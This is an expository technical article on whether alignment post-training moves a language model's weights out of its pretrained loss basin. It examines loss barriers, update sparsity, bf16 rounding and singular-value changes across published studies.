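# Does alignment post-training move a language model out of its pretrained basin?

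## What a basin is and how leaving one is tested

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the text so far. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Developers first pretrain the model on a very large body of text, which yields the base model. They then post-train it into an assistant or a reasoner, and this is when they try to instil most of the dispositions that matter for alignment, meaning stable tendencies to behave in a certain way across many prompts, such as refusing harmful requests. Researchers disagree about how deeply post-training instils these dispositions. Part of the evidence is geometric and concerns how far post-training moves the weights and whether they leave the region they were in after pretraining.

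Researchers treat each complete setting of a model's weights as a point in a space with one dimension per weight. A loss function gives each point a height, and these heights together form the loss landscape. In pretraining, the loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, and a loss of 2.0 nats means that the correct token typically received a probability of about 13.5%. Training moves the weights downhill through this landscape in small steps. A basin is a region of weight space where the loss stays low.

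### The stages of post-training

Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce example responses written by people or other models. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) defines the SFT loss as the cross-entropy with a target response, so it has the same form as the pretraining loss and differs only in the text it is computed on.

Preference training comes next in many pipelines. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare responses, developers fit a reward model to the comparisons, and reinforcement learning trains the language model to produce responses that score well. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) adjusts the probabilities of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) scores answers with a checker instead of human preferences,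 as in mathematics or code. According to the survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), SFT followed by reinforcement learning has become the dominant way to train reasoning models.

Reinforcement learning usually carries a leash. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes a policy (the model in training) that starts from the base model and has to stay close to it, so that its language does not drift. The usual measure of closeness is the KL divergence between the two models' output probabilities:

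KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) · log [ p(y) / q(y) ]

Here p is the model in training, q is the reference model, and the sum runs over possible responses y. The value is zero when the two models agree and grows as p assigns more probability to responses that are unlikely under q. Training maximises expected reward minus a multiple of this value.

The KL penalty lets a model nearly reverse its behavior on a narrow class of prompts with little penalty overall. Suppose the base model refuses a certain kind of request 10% of the time and the post-trained model refuses it 90% of the time. Counting only "refuses" and "complies" as outcomes, the divergence on those prompts is 0.8 × log 9, or about 1.76 nats. If they make up 1% of the training prompts, they add less than 0.02 nats to the average. The penalty also applies to outputs, so it doesn't directly limit how far the weights move.

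Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) restricts how the weights can change by freezing each chosen weight matrix and training a low-rank update to it, formed as the product of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, this means training about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. The rank limits how many independent directions the update can combine, but not how large the update can be.

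### Where the idea of a pretrained basin came from

The standard test for a shared basin comes from work on image classifiers. In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) trained a network for some number of steps, made two copies, and finished training each with its own random data order and random alterations of the images. They then measured the error along the straight line between the two finished networks, at weights (1−t)A + tB, where A and B are the networks' weights and t runs from 0 to 1. They counted the pair as linearly mode connected if the error did not rise appreciably along the line (their cutoff was 2%).

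When the copies separated at random initialisation, the test failed for every network but the smallest, and error on the line climbed to the level of random guessing. The test succeeded when they separated later, after 3% of training for a ResNet-20 trained on small images and after 20% for a ResNet-50 trained on the much larger ImageNet collection. The result did not change when Frankle and colleagues gave late copies of two networks the full training length, so having less training left in which to diverge does not explain why those copies agreed. Something early in training determines which linearly connected region the network will end in.

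Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, extended the test to fine-tuning, using image models pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned on photographs, clip art, quick sketches and chest X-rays. They found no performance barrier between two networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights, and some networks on the line between the two performed slightly better than either. There was a barrier between two networks trained from random weights, even when both started from the same random weights. Neyshabur and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning stays in the basin that pretraining found.

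They also complained that the literature uses "basin" loosely, and proposed defining it as a convex set of weights (one that contains the straight line between any two of its members) where the loss stays close to its average inside the set and rises outside it. For the photograph task, the two fine-tuned models were in a set where test error averaged 0.211 and typically differed from that average by at most 0.004.

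In the X-ray task, the two runs from pretrained weights ended about 200 units apart in weight space, and the two from random weights ended about 255 apart. The distances were similar, but only the second pair had a barrier between them, so distance alone did not determine whether there was a barrier.

The idea then came into general use. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of methods for combining models by their weights, describes fine-tuning as typically making relatively small changes and staying in the pretrained model's basin. The original evidence is narrower. It comes from image models and mainly compares two models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model, on the fine-tuning task. The alignment question is about a base model and its post-trained descendant. These two models are good at different things, so the definition of a barrier matters a good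 deal.

### Measuring a barrier

Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks*, define the loss barrier between models A and B as

max over t of { L((1−t)A + tB) − [(1−t)L(A) + tL(B)] }

where L is the chosen loss. The square bracket is the height of a straight ramp from one model's loss to the other's, and the barrier is the most by which the actual path rises above the ramp. Linear mode connectivity then means the absence of a significant barrier. Frankle and colleagues had instead subtracted the plain mean of the two end values:

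max over t of L((1−t)A + tB) − ½[L(A) + L(B)]

The two versions give the same barrier when the ends have equal loss, which was roughly true of the sibling networks for which Frankle and colleagues designed theirs. They give different barriers for a base model and its descendant. Suppose that on web text the base model has a loss of 2.0 and the post-trained model 2.6, and that the loss rises steadily along the path between them but stays below the ramp, reaching 2.25 at the midpoint, where the ramp is at 2.3. The mean of the ends is 2.3 and the highest loss on the path is 2.6, at the post-trained model, so the mean-based version gives a barrier of 0.3 even though there is no obstacle. The ramp-based version gives zero, because the loss is below the ramp everywhere except at the ends, where the two are equal.

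This fault is general. The maximum always includes the worse endpoint, so the mean-based barrier can never be less than half the gap between the two endpoint losses. Real gaps can be much smaller than the one in the example. In *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training*, Wang (2026) found that base models in four families had losses 0.04 to 0.09 nats lower than their post-trained versions on a set of Wikipedia text. The mean-based formula would still turn those gaps into apparent barriers of at least 0.02 to 0.045 nats. Both versions remain in use. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) subtracts the mean, which is reasonable when independently trained models have similar losses.

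The ramp-based formula can also give a barrier of zero when the loss has risen a lot. For example, if a post-trained model were so damaged that its web-text loss was 7.0, and the loss climbed evenly along the path from 2.0, the barrier would be zero even though the model was no longer in a region of low loss. A claim about a basin therefore needs the losses at both ends as well as the barrier, and some judgement of how high is too high.

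The loss along a path can also dip, rise and dip again on its way to the higher endpoint while staying below the straight line between the two endpoint losses, so the barrier measure misses the hump. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) therefore uses a stricter measure, the convexity gap, which is the largest barrier on any sub-segment of the straight path between the two models.

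### Which loss

Everything so far depends on L, and researchers have at least three candidates for it.

Loss on pretraining text is the natural measure of whether a model has left the *pretrained* basin, because it is the loss that pretraining reduced. On the post-training objective, the base model does poorly, and a smooth fall in loss along the line from the base model to the post-trained model is close to what training was supposed to produce. It is therefore weak evidence that the model stayed in the basin. With reinforcement learning, this test is also harder to run. As *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026) stresses, the model learns from its own generations, so there is no fixed text on which to compute a loss. An experimenter has to sample new responses from every model on the line and score them.

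Benchmark scores are the third candidate and probably the most convenient. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) compares a model trained with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm, with one trained by evolution strategies, which try random changes to the weights and move towards those that score well. Task accuracy held up at three points between the two, and the paper concludes that they share a loss basin. This result covers only accuracy on those tasks, and only between two post-trained models. Accuracy counts only whether the final answer is right, so the model's probabilities can worsen for some time before the score changes. Three points could also miss a narrow rise in loss.

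Some papers use the word "basin" without measuring loss. *System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation* (Yang, Si and colleagues, 2026) places an instruction-following model and a reasoning model in the same "optimization basin" because the cosine similarity of their weights exceeds 0.99 in every layer. Cosine similarity measures the angle between two sets of weights, and the X-ray models above show why this kind of proximity is a poor substitute for a loss test. The paper's benchmark scores for models interpolated between the two are better evidence for its claim than the cosine similarity.

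Whether the same two models appear to share a basin can depend on which loss is measured. In *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, Lin and Wang (2026) studied small networks that fit their training examples long before they perform well on new ones. They briefly disturbed training at different times and measured the ramp-based barrier between the disturbed and undisturbed runs. In one setting, early disturbances produced a clear barrier in training loss, but the barrier in test loss, measured along the same lines between the same weights, stayed near zero across most of the range.

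### Lines and perturbations

The line test covers a single direction, from one trained model towards another. A second test starts from one model and moves its weights in directions not taken from any training run, usually by adding random noise, to find how far they can move before performance fails. Neyshabur and colleagues describe a flat basin as one where small local perturbations do no harm, and a narrow basin as one where the loss soon rises sharply.

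In *BUMP*, Kiss, Muntag and colleagues (2026) give a simple example of such a test on image classifiers. They moved a trained network's weights in a random direction, as far as the distance to a second trained network, and accuracy hardly changed. When they moved the weights toward a point five times as far away, accuracy held for a short stretch and then dropped sharply.

The two tests can disagree. Two models may each tolerate a good deal of noise even though the loss rises on the line between them. The loss may also stay level along that line but rise steeply on either side, as in a narrow valley. Random noise has a further weakness in spaces of billions of dimensions. It spreads over all of them, so only a tiny part of it falls along any one direction, including the few that might matter most for a given behaviour. A model that withstands random noise may therefore still be fragile to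 a much smaller change in a chosen direction.

### Two readings

If post-training moves a model's weights only slightly, and an unobstructed path through weight space leads back to the base model, one reading is that most of what the model is comes from pretraining. On this reading, the new dispositions are probably shallow changes that further training could remove. Some findings on capabilities fit this. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* describes experiments in which the base model matches the reasoning model trained from it once both have enough attempts at each problem, which suggests that reinforcement learning brought out an ability the base model already had.

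The distance a model's weights move is weak evidence of how deeply the model has changed. Reordering a layer's hidden units, along with their connections, moves the weights to a different point but leaves the network's function unchanged, a fact Entezari and colleagues build on. So a large distance can mean no change in behaviour. A short distance doesn't guarantee a small or shallow change either, because the network may be far more sensitive to weight changes in some directions than in others.

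The opposite reading is that the model has moved, because its behaviour has changed. A model that used to continue any text now refuses, reasons at length or adopts a consistent character, and this matters to everyone who uses it. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) describes the dispute over capabilities. Some researchers find that reinforcement learning mostly sharpens the base model's existing distribution, while others find that it adds new capabilities.

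Juneja and colleagues give the best direct evidence linking behaviour to basins. They fine-tuned many copies of BERT, an early text model, on tasks such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in random seed, but they fell into clusters with large loss barriers between them. The clusters matched different strategies. Models in one treated a sentence as an unordered bag of words, and models in another relied on syntax. Here, differences in behaviour marked different basins after ordinary fine-tuning from the same pretrained model. The result may not carry over to assistants, because the seed also set the starting weights of a newly added output layer, which assistants do not normally receive.

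The behavioural reading also has a weak step, because averaging loss over web text can hide large changes on rare tokens. Suppose one token in 100,000 of web text belongs to a passage where a disposition to refuse makes any difference, and post-training raises the loss on those tokens by 5 nats, a huge increase. The average loss would rise by only 0.00005 nats, far below the gaps that Wang measured. The model would therefore appear to have barely moved, even if it now answered harmful requests very differently.

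## How many weights post-training changes

The easiest measurement of post-training involves no loss at all. Anyone who has a model's weights from before and after a training stage can compare them one by one and count how many differ. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, did this with publicly released models and found that reinforcement learning leaves most stored weights where they were. They define update sparsity as

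sparsity = 1 − (number of weights that changed) / (total number of weights)

and treat two values as equal if they differ by no more than 0.00001.

Across ten models, reinforcement learning left between 68.5% and 96.0% of weights unchanged. The figure was 86.0% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model that DeepSeek trained directly from a base model with about 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning. Three SFT stages left only 6% to 15% of weights unchanged. Mukherjee and colleagues class preference methods such as DPO as reinforcement learning, so the higher range covers both preference training and RLVR. However, their appendix includes a preference-trained model that falls below that range, with 53.2% of weights unchanged. The changes were spread fairly evenly across the layers, except that the small normalisation layers hardly changed.

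How many weights change may depend more on the training text than on whether the method is reinforcement learning. Mukherjee and colleagues found that removing the KL penalty and gradient clipping barely affected the share of weights left unchanged (68.8% without them, 69.8% with them). The share varied much more with the training text. SFT on a model's own answers, filtered for correctness, left 91.2% of weights unchanged, while DPO on text unlike the model's own output left only about 7%. Their explanation is that a model needs little adjustment to learn from text to which it already assigns high probability. Some of these comparisons use public checkpoints with different training settings, so they don't isolate the effect of the text.

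### Retraining only the changed weights

Mukherjee and colleagues tested whether the unchanged weights mattered by training two models twice, one with DPO and one with an online method called PRIME. The first run trained all the weights. The second started from the same model and used the same data and settings, but updated only the weights that had changed in the first run. The second runs scored slightly higher on average, with 41.9 against 40.3 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for DPO, and 72.2 against 69.8 on a mathematics test for PRIME.

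The restricted runs also ended at nearly the same weights as the full runs. For DPO 94.0% of weights matched, and for PRIME 90.5%. In both cases, all weights matched to within 0.0001. Much of this agreement follows from the design, since the weights outside the subnetwork were frozen in the restricted run and, by definition, hardly moved in the full run. If the subnetworks were about as large as those in the released DPO and PRIME models (19% and 23% of weights), then about a third of the weights inside the DPO subnetwork differed, and about two fifths for PRIME. The 0.0001 tolerance is also loose for a learning rate of 0.0000005, because a weight would need 200 full-size steps to move that far. The test scores are better evidence that the weights outside the subnetwork could have stayed frozen.

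Different runs also tended to change the same weights. When two DPO runs differed only in random seed, about 60.5% of the weights that changed in one also changed in the other, compared with 36.7% expected by chance. When the seed, data and algorithm all differed, PRIME changed 59.1% of the weights that DPO changed, compared with 23.0% expected by chance. Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that the pretrained model contains a partly reusable subnetwork.

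### What rounding hides

Developers usually store these models in bf16, a 16-bit number format with 7 fraction bits. This gives 128 evenly spaced values between one power of two and the next. A weight near 0.1 lies between 1/16 and 1/8, where the spacing is 1/2,048, or about 0.00049. The stored value changes only once the underlying number has moved more than half that spacing, about 0.00024.

Reinforcement learning changes weights in very small steps. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a learning rate of 0.000001, and Adam, the usual optimizer, typically moves a weight by no more than about the learning rate in one step. At that rate, a weight near 0.1 must move in the same direction for about 240 steps before its stored value changes. A weight near 0.001 needs only four steps, because the format stores small numbers more finely. At a learning rate of 0.00002, the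 weight near 0.1 would need only about a dozen steps.

The steps add up only if the training software keeps a second copy of the weights in a more precise format, usually 32-bit. If it kept the weights only in bf16, each small step would round back to the old value, and the weight near 0.1 would never change.

*Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) measured the effect in five models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. About 99% of the bf16 values stayed the same from one training step to the next, even though about 99% of the weights received a non-zero gradient. This is evidence against Mukherjee and colleagues' description of about 70% of weights as untouched throughout training. Nearly all the weights probably received small updates, most of them too small to change the bf16 values.

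The optimizer also affects how many weights change. *Do We Need Adam?* (2026) found that plain gradient descent changed far fewer weights than AdamW, a common variant of Adam. It conjectures that AdamW enlarges the steps for weights with small gradients, so more of those steps exceed the rounding threshold.

Zhu and colleagues also object to the fixed tolerance of 0.00001. Under that rule, 0.000001 and 0.000002 count as equal, although one is twice the other and about 134 bf16 spacings separate them. Any weight smaller than about 0.002 can move to the neighbouring bf16 value without counting as changed. Mukherjee and colleagues report in their appendix that a tolerance close to zero lowers the sparsity of their most sparsely updated model from 96.0% to 71.8%, and that of a model trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, from 80.8% to 52.5%. Their least sparse main result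 barely changes, from 68.5% to 68.1%.

Zhu and colleagues therefore count two weights as equal if they differ by no more than a thousandth of the larger one, which for bf16 values means their bits must be identical. By this measure, reinforcement learning left 36% to 92% of weights unchanged in twelve comparisons, and SFT left 0.6% to 18.8% unchanged in three. Even with this correction, reinforcement learning changed a smaller share of the weights than SFT did, but it still changed more than half of the stored weights in three of the twelve comparisons.

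The sparsity is less robust than the contrast. It largely disappeared when Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate. They also cite an experiment by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal in which 32-bit storage removed most of it without improving task performance. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (2026) reports that fine-tuning small models with 32-bit weights at a learning rate of 0.00002 left at most about 0.001% of the attention and feed-forward weights unchanged. The higher learning rate and the finer format both tend to reduce sparsity, so this result doesn't separate their effects.

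### Where the changes land

Rounding explains why small weight changes are invisible, but Zhu and colleagues argue that it can't explain which weights change. Their software accumulates gradients and stores the optimizer state in 32 bits, so small updates in a consistent direction should eventually become visible.

Some arithmetic supports them. Their 320-step runs on a 1.5-billion-parameter model made four updates per step, for a total of 1,280. If every update moved a weight by a millionth in the same direction, the weight would move about 0.0013, five times what a weight near 0.1 needs to change. If the directions were random, it would typically move only about 0.00004 and appear unchanged. So whether a weight of that size changes depends on how consistently training moves it in one direction, as well as on how coarse the number format is.

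Zhu and colleagues then compared five models trained separately from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model. For each pair, they divided the number of weights that changed in both by the number that changed in at least one. In the layer they examined, this overlap averaged 0.55 to 0.60, depending on the matrix, compared with 0.37 to 0.47 expected by chance. The changed weights formed stripes along rows or columns. In a run they tracked over time, the stripes stayed in place as more weights changed. They attribute the pattern to a limit on how far each training step can shift the model's outputs, combined with the geometry of the pretrained weights.

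Weight size could account for part of the overlap. Runs from the same starting model share the same small weights, which need the least movement to register as changed, and Zhu and colleagues found that changes fall on small weights more often than chance predicts. Their chance baseline adjusts for how many weights changed in each run but not for how large those weights were. The overlap that Mukherjee and colleagues found has the same weakness, so the percentages are weaker evidence for a reusable subnetwork than they appear.

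### Five runs from one model

The same five models are also the best available comparison of short and long training from a common start.

| Model | Algorithm | Training data | Weights unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR | GRPO | mathematics | 53.8% |
| Archer-Code | GRPO | code | 52.5% |
| DeepCoder | GRPO | code | 45.5% |
| ProRL | GRPO | mixed | 38.4% |
| ProRL v2 | REINFORCE++ | mixed | 36.3% |

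The two ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning) models trained for more than 3,000 steps and kept the fewest weights unchanged. Longer training could be the reason, but so could their broader mixture of mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction-following, which might change more weights even in a short run. The second model also used a different algorithm. The two code models share an algorithm and a subject but still differ by 7 points, so other settings must matter as well.

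Following a single run over time avoids this problem. Mukherjee and colleagues examined 21 checkpoints from one PRIME run and saw the share of unchanged weights fall, then level off at around 80%. Zhu and colleagues saw the share of changed weights grow between steps 240 and 1,200 of a run on the 1.5-billion-parameter model. Longer training seems to change more weights, but it isn't clear whether the number always levels off. Mukherjee and colleagues point to DeepSeek-R1-Zero, where 86.0% of weights were unchanged after a run more than 20 times as long as PRIME's. But that is a different model with different training, so it can't show what would have happened if the PRIME run had continued.

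### How large the changes are

The number of changed weights doesn't show how large the changes are. The relative change is a better guide to distance. It is the norm of the update (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) divided by the norm of the weights before post-training.

*What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a relative change of about 0.11% in both the attention and the feed-forward weights after a full reinforcement-learning run on a 14-billion-parameter model, and a smaller change in the embeddings and output layer. No weight moved by more than 1% of the standard deviation of the weights in its tensor. There is no changed subnetwork at that threshold, and the paper concludes that whether one exists depends on the threshold used. A LoRA run on a 32-billion-parameter model produced a change about seven times smaller, although the two runs also differed in model and number format.

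*Sparse but Critical* (2026) compares reinforcement learning with SFT from the same starting models, Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B. By its measure of relative change, reinforcement learning moved the weights about 0.14% in both cases, while SFT moved them 0.35% and 0.94%, between two and seven times as far. The smaller total under reinforcement learning doesn't show that the changes were sparse, though the paper takes it as support for sparse, targeted changes.

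The difference in size between SFT updates and those from reinforcement learning or preference training is usually larger when the stages run in sequence. *GRRR* (Qi, Tang and Zhu, 2026) studied 12 chains of released models, including a Llama 3 model trained by RLHF and others trained with DPO or RLVR. Where reinforcement learning or preference training followed SFT, its update was between 0.004 and 0.17 times the size of the total change from the starting model. SFT accounted for nearly all the distance in every chain.

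How far SFT moves the weights depends on how long it runs, however. *When RL Fails after SFT* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on the same mathematics data for 2 epochs and for 32. Two epochs moved the weights moderately, while 32 moved them very far, with sharp spikes. The reinforcement learning that followed made much smaller changes and, according to the paper, is unlikely to reverse distortion that large.

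One set of measurements, from *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025), seems to contradict all this. About 98% of parameters had changed in every post-trained variant of Qwen3-14B the paper examined, including the reinforcement-learning variant, whose total change was close to that of the SFT variants. By contrast, Zhu and colleagues found 68.3% of weights unchanged in a reinforcement-learning model of the same size and family.

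The choice of starting checkpoint could explain the conflict. Zhu and colleagues compare their model with Qwen3-14B-Base. Qi and colleagues list the same model as a descendant of Qwen3-14B, the name of a release that had already been post-trained, and find that its update is nearly identical in size and direction to that of its SFT counterpart. If both models started from the base model, measuring from the post-trained release would add the same large difference to each update, which would explain the similarity. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* may have made the same comparison. The 68.3% of identical values is hard to explain unless the model started from Qwen3-14B-Base, so Zhu and colleagues' figure is probably more reliable.

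### Which models the counts cover

All these figures come from open-weight models, because outsiders can't compare weights that a developer keeps private. Most of the models are small by current standards. Qi and colleagues cover models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, and the largest model in Zhu and colleagues' main comparison has 30 billion. Mukherjee and colleagues include a 70-billion-parameter model and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which dates from early 2025 and is the only model in these studies from a very large reinforcement-learning run.

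Extrapolating would be risky. Mukherjee and colleagues observe that larger models within a family tend to have sparser updates, with 95.2% of weights unchanged in the 70-billion-parameter DPO model and 81.4% in the 8-billion-parameter version. If developers train larger models at lower learning rates, rounding alone could produce some of that trend. Heavier training would make updates less sparse, as it seems to have done within single runs.

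### From a count to a basin

A high count of unchanged weights limits movement. If a weight starts at a bf16 value and ends with the same stored value, its net movement is at most about 0.4% of its size. If developers deploy the bf16 copy, any change in behaviour must come from the weights whose stored values changed.

But the count doesn't measure how far those other weights moved. If every weight in a model grew by 0.01%, the sparsity in 32-bit storage would be close to zero, yet the relative change would be only 0.01%. If instead 1% of the weights, of typical size, switched sign, the sparsity would be 99% and the relative change would be 20%, or 2,000 times as large.

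The norms of the updates are more informative. If two models had weights of equal norm pointing in unrelated directions, they would be about 1.4 times that norm apart. *What Broke & Why* and *Sparse but Critical* measured full fine-tuning updates of about 0.1% to 1% of the weights' norm, so these post-trained models are more than a hundred times closer to their starting points than two unrelated models would be to each other. That makes a shared basin plausible, but distance alone didn't determine whether the X-ray networks of Neyshabur and colleagues shared a basin, and a small change in a sensitive direction can still harm a model.

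A low count of unchanged weights doesn't show that a model has left its basin either. In one pipeline that Zhu and colleagues examined, SFT left only 0.6% of the stored weights unchanged. Reinforcement learning then left 69.5% of the SFT model's weights unchanged, but the finished model still shares almost no stored values with its base model. Each weight may have moved only slightly, though, and the loss on pretraining text may hardly have risen. Counting unchanged weights can't show whether the loss rose, because measuring it requires running the model on text.

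## Which directions the changes take, and why

A network is more sensitive to weight changes in some directions than in others, so researchers also study the direction of post-training updates. They usually analyze each weight matrix separately, in terms of singular values.

### Singular values and principal directions

A weight matrix turns an input vector into an output vector, and it stretches some inputs more than others. For example, the matrix with rows (3, 1) and (1, 3) turns (1, 1) into (4, 4), which is four times as long, and (1, −1) into (2, −2), which is twice as long. These are the largest and smallest factors by which it stretches any input, so its singular values are 4 and 2. Each singular value has an input direction and an output direction, called singular vectors. The principal directions are the ones with the largest singular values, here the direction of (1, 1). The list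 of singular values is the matrix's spectrum.

An update can change the singular values, the singular vectors or both. Adding 0.05 to all four entries raises the larger singular value from 4 to 4.1 and leaves the singular vectors unchanged. An equally large update, adding 0.05 to the first column and subtracting 0.05 from the second, rotates the principal input direction by about 1.9 degrees and the principal output direction by about 1.0 degree, but barely changes the singular values (to about 4.002 and 1.999).

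### From a KL limit to a limit on the weights

In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu and colleagues argue that RLVR steers its updates away from the principal directions of the pretrained weights. Their explanation starts from the fact that RLVR is on-policy, meaning the model learns from responses it has just generated. Each step moves the model towards a target distribution, which is the old model's distribution reweighted to favour responses that scored well. They show that, for a small enough step, the KL divergence between the new and old models is at most about the divergence between this target and the old model. Some algorithms have no KL penalty but still keep the divergence per step small by clipping the change in each token's probability.

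The next part turns this limit on outputs into a limit on weights. For a small step Δ, the KL divergence is roughly ½ΔᵀFΔ, where F is the Fisher information matrix, a measure of how strongly the output probabilities respond to weight changes in each direction. If that response is at least μ in every direction the step can take, and the divergence is at most K, then approximately

‖Δ‖ ≤ √(2K/μ)

Finally, Zhu and colleagues apply a 1972 theorem by Wedin, which limits how far an update can rotate the principal directions. The sine of the rotation angle is at most the size of the update divided by the gap between the singular values on either side of the cut. In the two-by-two example, the gap is 2 and the update has size 0.1, so the rotation can't exceed 2.9 degrees. It's also true that no singular value can change by more than the size of the update. They conclude that on-policy steps preserve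 the pretrained spectrum and move the weights in low-curvature directions, which change the model's behaviour little. Rounding then hides many of the smallest changes.

I would separate two claims here, but the theorem supports only one of them.

It shows that a small update leaves the spectrum nearly intact, which is equally true of a small SFT update. It doesn't show that reinforcement learning avoids the principal directions. The weight limit is also loosest in the low-curvature directions, where μ is small. With K at 0.0001 nats, the limit is 0.014 if μ is 1, but 1.4 if μ is 0.0001. So a KL limit favors updates in these directions but hardly restricts their size.

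### Adding up the steps

The limit also covers only one step. After 3,000 steps of equal length, the weights would be about 55 step lengths from the start (the square root of 3,000) if the steps pointed in random directions, and 3,000 step lengths away if they all pointed the same way. KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the distance, as long as the sensitivity stays the same. A divergence of a millionth of a nat per step would therefore grow to about 0.003 nats in the random case and, in the straight case, to about 9 nats, an enormous change in behaviour.

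Real training probably falls between the two. Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025) found in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* that the leading part of the update evolves almost linearly. A small step size therefore can't guarantee that a long run ends near its starting point, and only measuring the finished model can show whether it did.

### What happens to the spectrum

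Zhu and colleagues made such measurements on three sets of models: an 8-billion-parameter pipeline of SFT followed by RLVR, a 1.5-billion-parameter model after a long RLVR run, and two 14-billion-parameter models, one trained with SFT and the other with RLVR, that reached similar scores in mathematics. RLVR left the singular values almost identical to those of the starting model and rotated the principal directions only slightly. SFT changed both much more.

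Much of this contrast could come from the size of the updates. Cai and colleagues found that SFT and distillation (training on a stronger model's responses) produced updates one to two orders of magnitude larger than reinforcement learning did. Larger updates can rotate the principal directions further, even if they aren't concentrated in those directions.

*ISO* (Zhu, Cong and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with the same first author, addresses this problem by measuring how far a trained matrix is from the nearest matrix with the starting model's singular values. This distance is the square root of the summed squared differences between the starting and trained lists of singular values. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model after more than 3,000 RLVR updates, it was about 0.01% of the norm of the starting weights and 3% of the total distance the weights had moved. Those figures imply that the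 weights moved by about 0.3% of their starting norm, in line with the sizes in the previous section. In a separate run on Qwen3-4B-Base, checked every 10 updates up to update 190, changes to the singular values made up about 1.6% of the movement.

A random update would give similar percentages, so they don't show that RLVR avoids changing the spectrum. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million entries but only 4,096 singular values. For a small update in a random direction, the part that changes the singular values would typically have 1/4,096 of the update's squared length, or about 1.6% of its length.

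*ISO* corrects for this by dividing the measured share of squared length by the share expected from a random update. A ratio of 1 means no preference either way. The averages for the 1.5-billion-parameter RLVR model ranged from 1.02 to 1.35 across matrix types, so RLVR changed the spectrum about as much as random noise of the same size would. The averages for the preceding SFT stage ranged from 89 to 1,364.

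The two stages started from different weights, so *ISO* repeated the comparison with two models trained from the same Qwen2.5-14B base. The averages were 1.4 to 3.2 for RLVR and 117 to 4,810 for SFT. SFT moved the singular values by about 1% of the weights' norm in most types of matrix and by about 40% in the attention layers' output projection. RLVR moved them by about 0.0006%.

The methods therefore do differ, but SFT is the unusual one. Weight decay, a common setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, may be the cause. Shrinking a whole matrix by the same factor changes only its singular values, and *ISO* describes the spectrum of the smaller SFT model as contracting. If so, part of the difference between the methods comes from training settings and the length of the run rather than from what the model learned.

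*ISO* also tested whether the small changes to the spectrum mattered. Restoring the original singular values in a trained model, while keeping its new singular vectors, preserved most of the gains from RLVR. This is weak evidence, because restoring the values undoes only about 3% of the movement. A stricter test is to freeze the singular values from the start of training. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the average mathematics score rose from 13.4 to 29.4 with frozen singular values, and to 29.6 when they could change. So RLVR can produce large gains by rotating the singular vectors alone.

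The rotation of the singular vectors is harder to measure. *ISO* paired the vectors by rank before and after training and found that RLVR had rotated them mildly, while SFT had left many pairs nearly at right angles. However, two singular vectors with almost equal singular values can swap places or mix after a tiny change, so *ISO* treats these angles only as a rough check.

### Which weights move

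Zhu and colleagues have other evidence that RLVR avoids the principal directions. They rebuilt each pretrained matrix from its largest singular values alone and called the largest entries of the result principal weights. Other researchers had found that disturbing these weights sharply harms reasoning. RLVR changed fewer of them than expected by chance.

Rounding could produce much of this pattern, because principal weights tend to be large and bf16 hides more of the changes to large weights. RLVR would then seem to avoid principal weights even if training updated all weights equally.

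Zhu and colleagues also tried training only some of the weights. Training only the half with the highest principal scores moved the model away from the base model slowly and gave the worst results. Training the other half plus the small weights, about 70% of the total, closely followed full training and reached similar accuracy. This is better evidence because it concerns what the model learned. But if the software generates responses from a bf16 copy of the weights, a change to a large weight has no effect until it is big enough to alter the rounded value, so rounding may have slowed the principal-only run as well.

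To test whether the pretrained weights determine which positions training changes, Zhu and colleagues altered two layers of Qwen3-4B-Base without changing what the model computes. In attention, one matrix produces values and another converts them into the layer's output. Rotating the values in the first matrix and reversing the rotation in the second changes nearly every weight in both but leaves the function the same. They rotated layer 25 this way, and in layer 20 they also reordered the attention heads, the parallel units that make up the layer. They then trained the altered model and compared the positions of the changed weights with those from training the original model. The overlap fell to chance level in the two altered layers and stayed high in the others.

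They call this strong causal evidence that pretrained geometry steers the updates. The experiment rules out the idea that certain positions in a matrix attract changes regardless of the weights stored there. But plain gradient descent on a rotated layer would learn a rotated version of the same update, so the changed positions would no longer match even though the network had learned the same thing. The experiment therefore can't show that the principal directions steer the updates.

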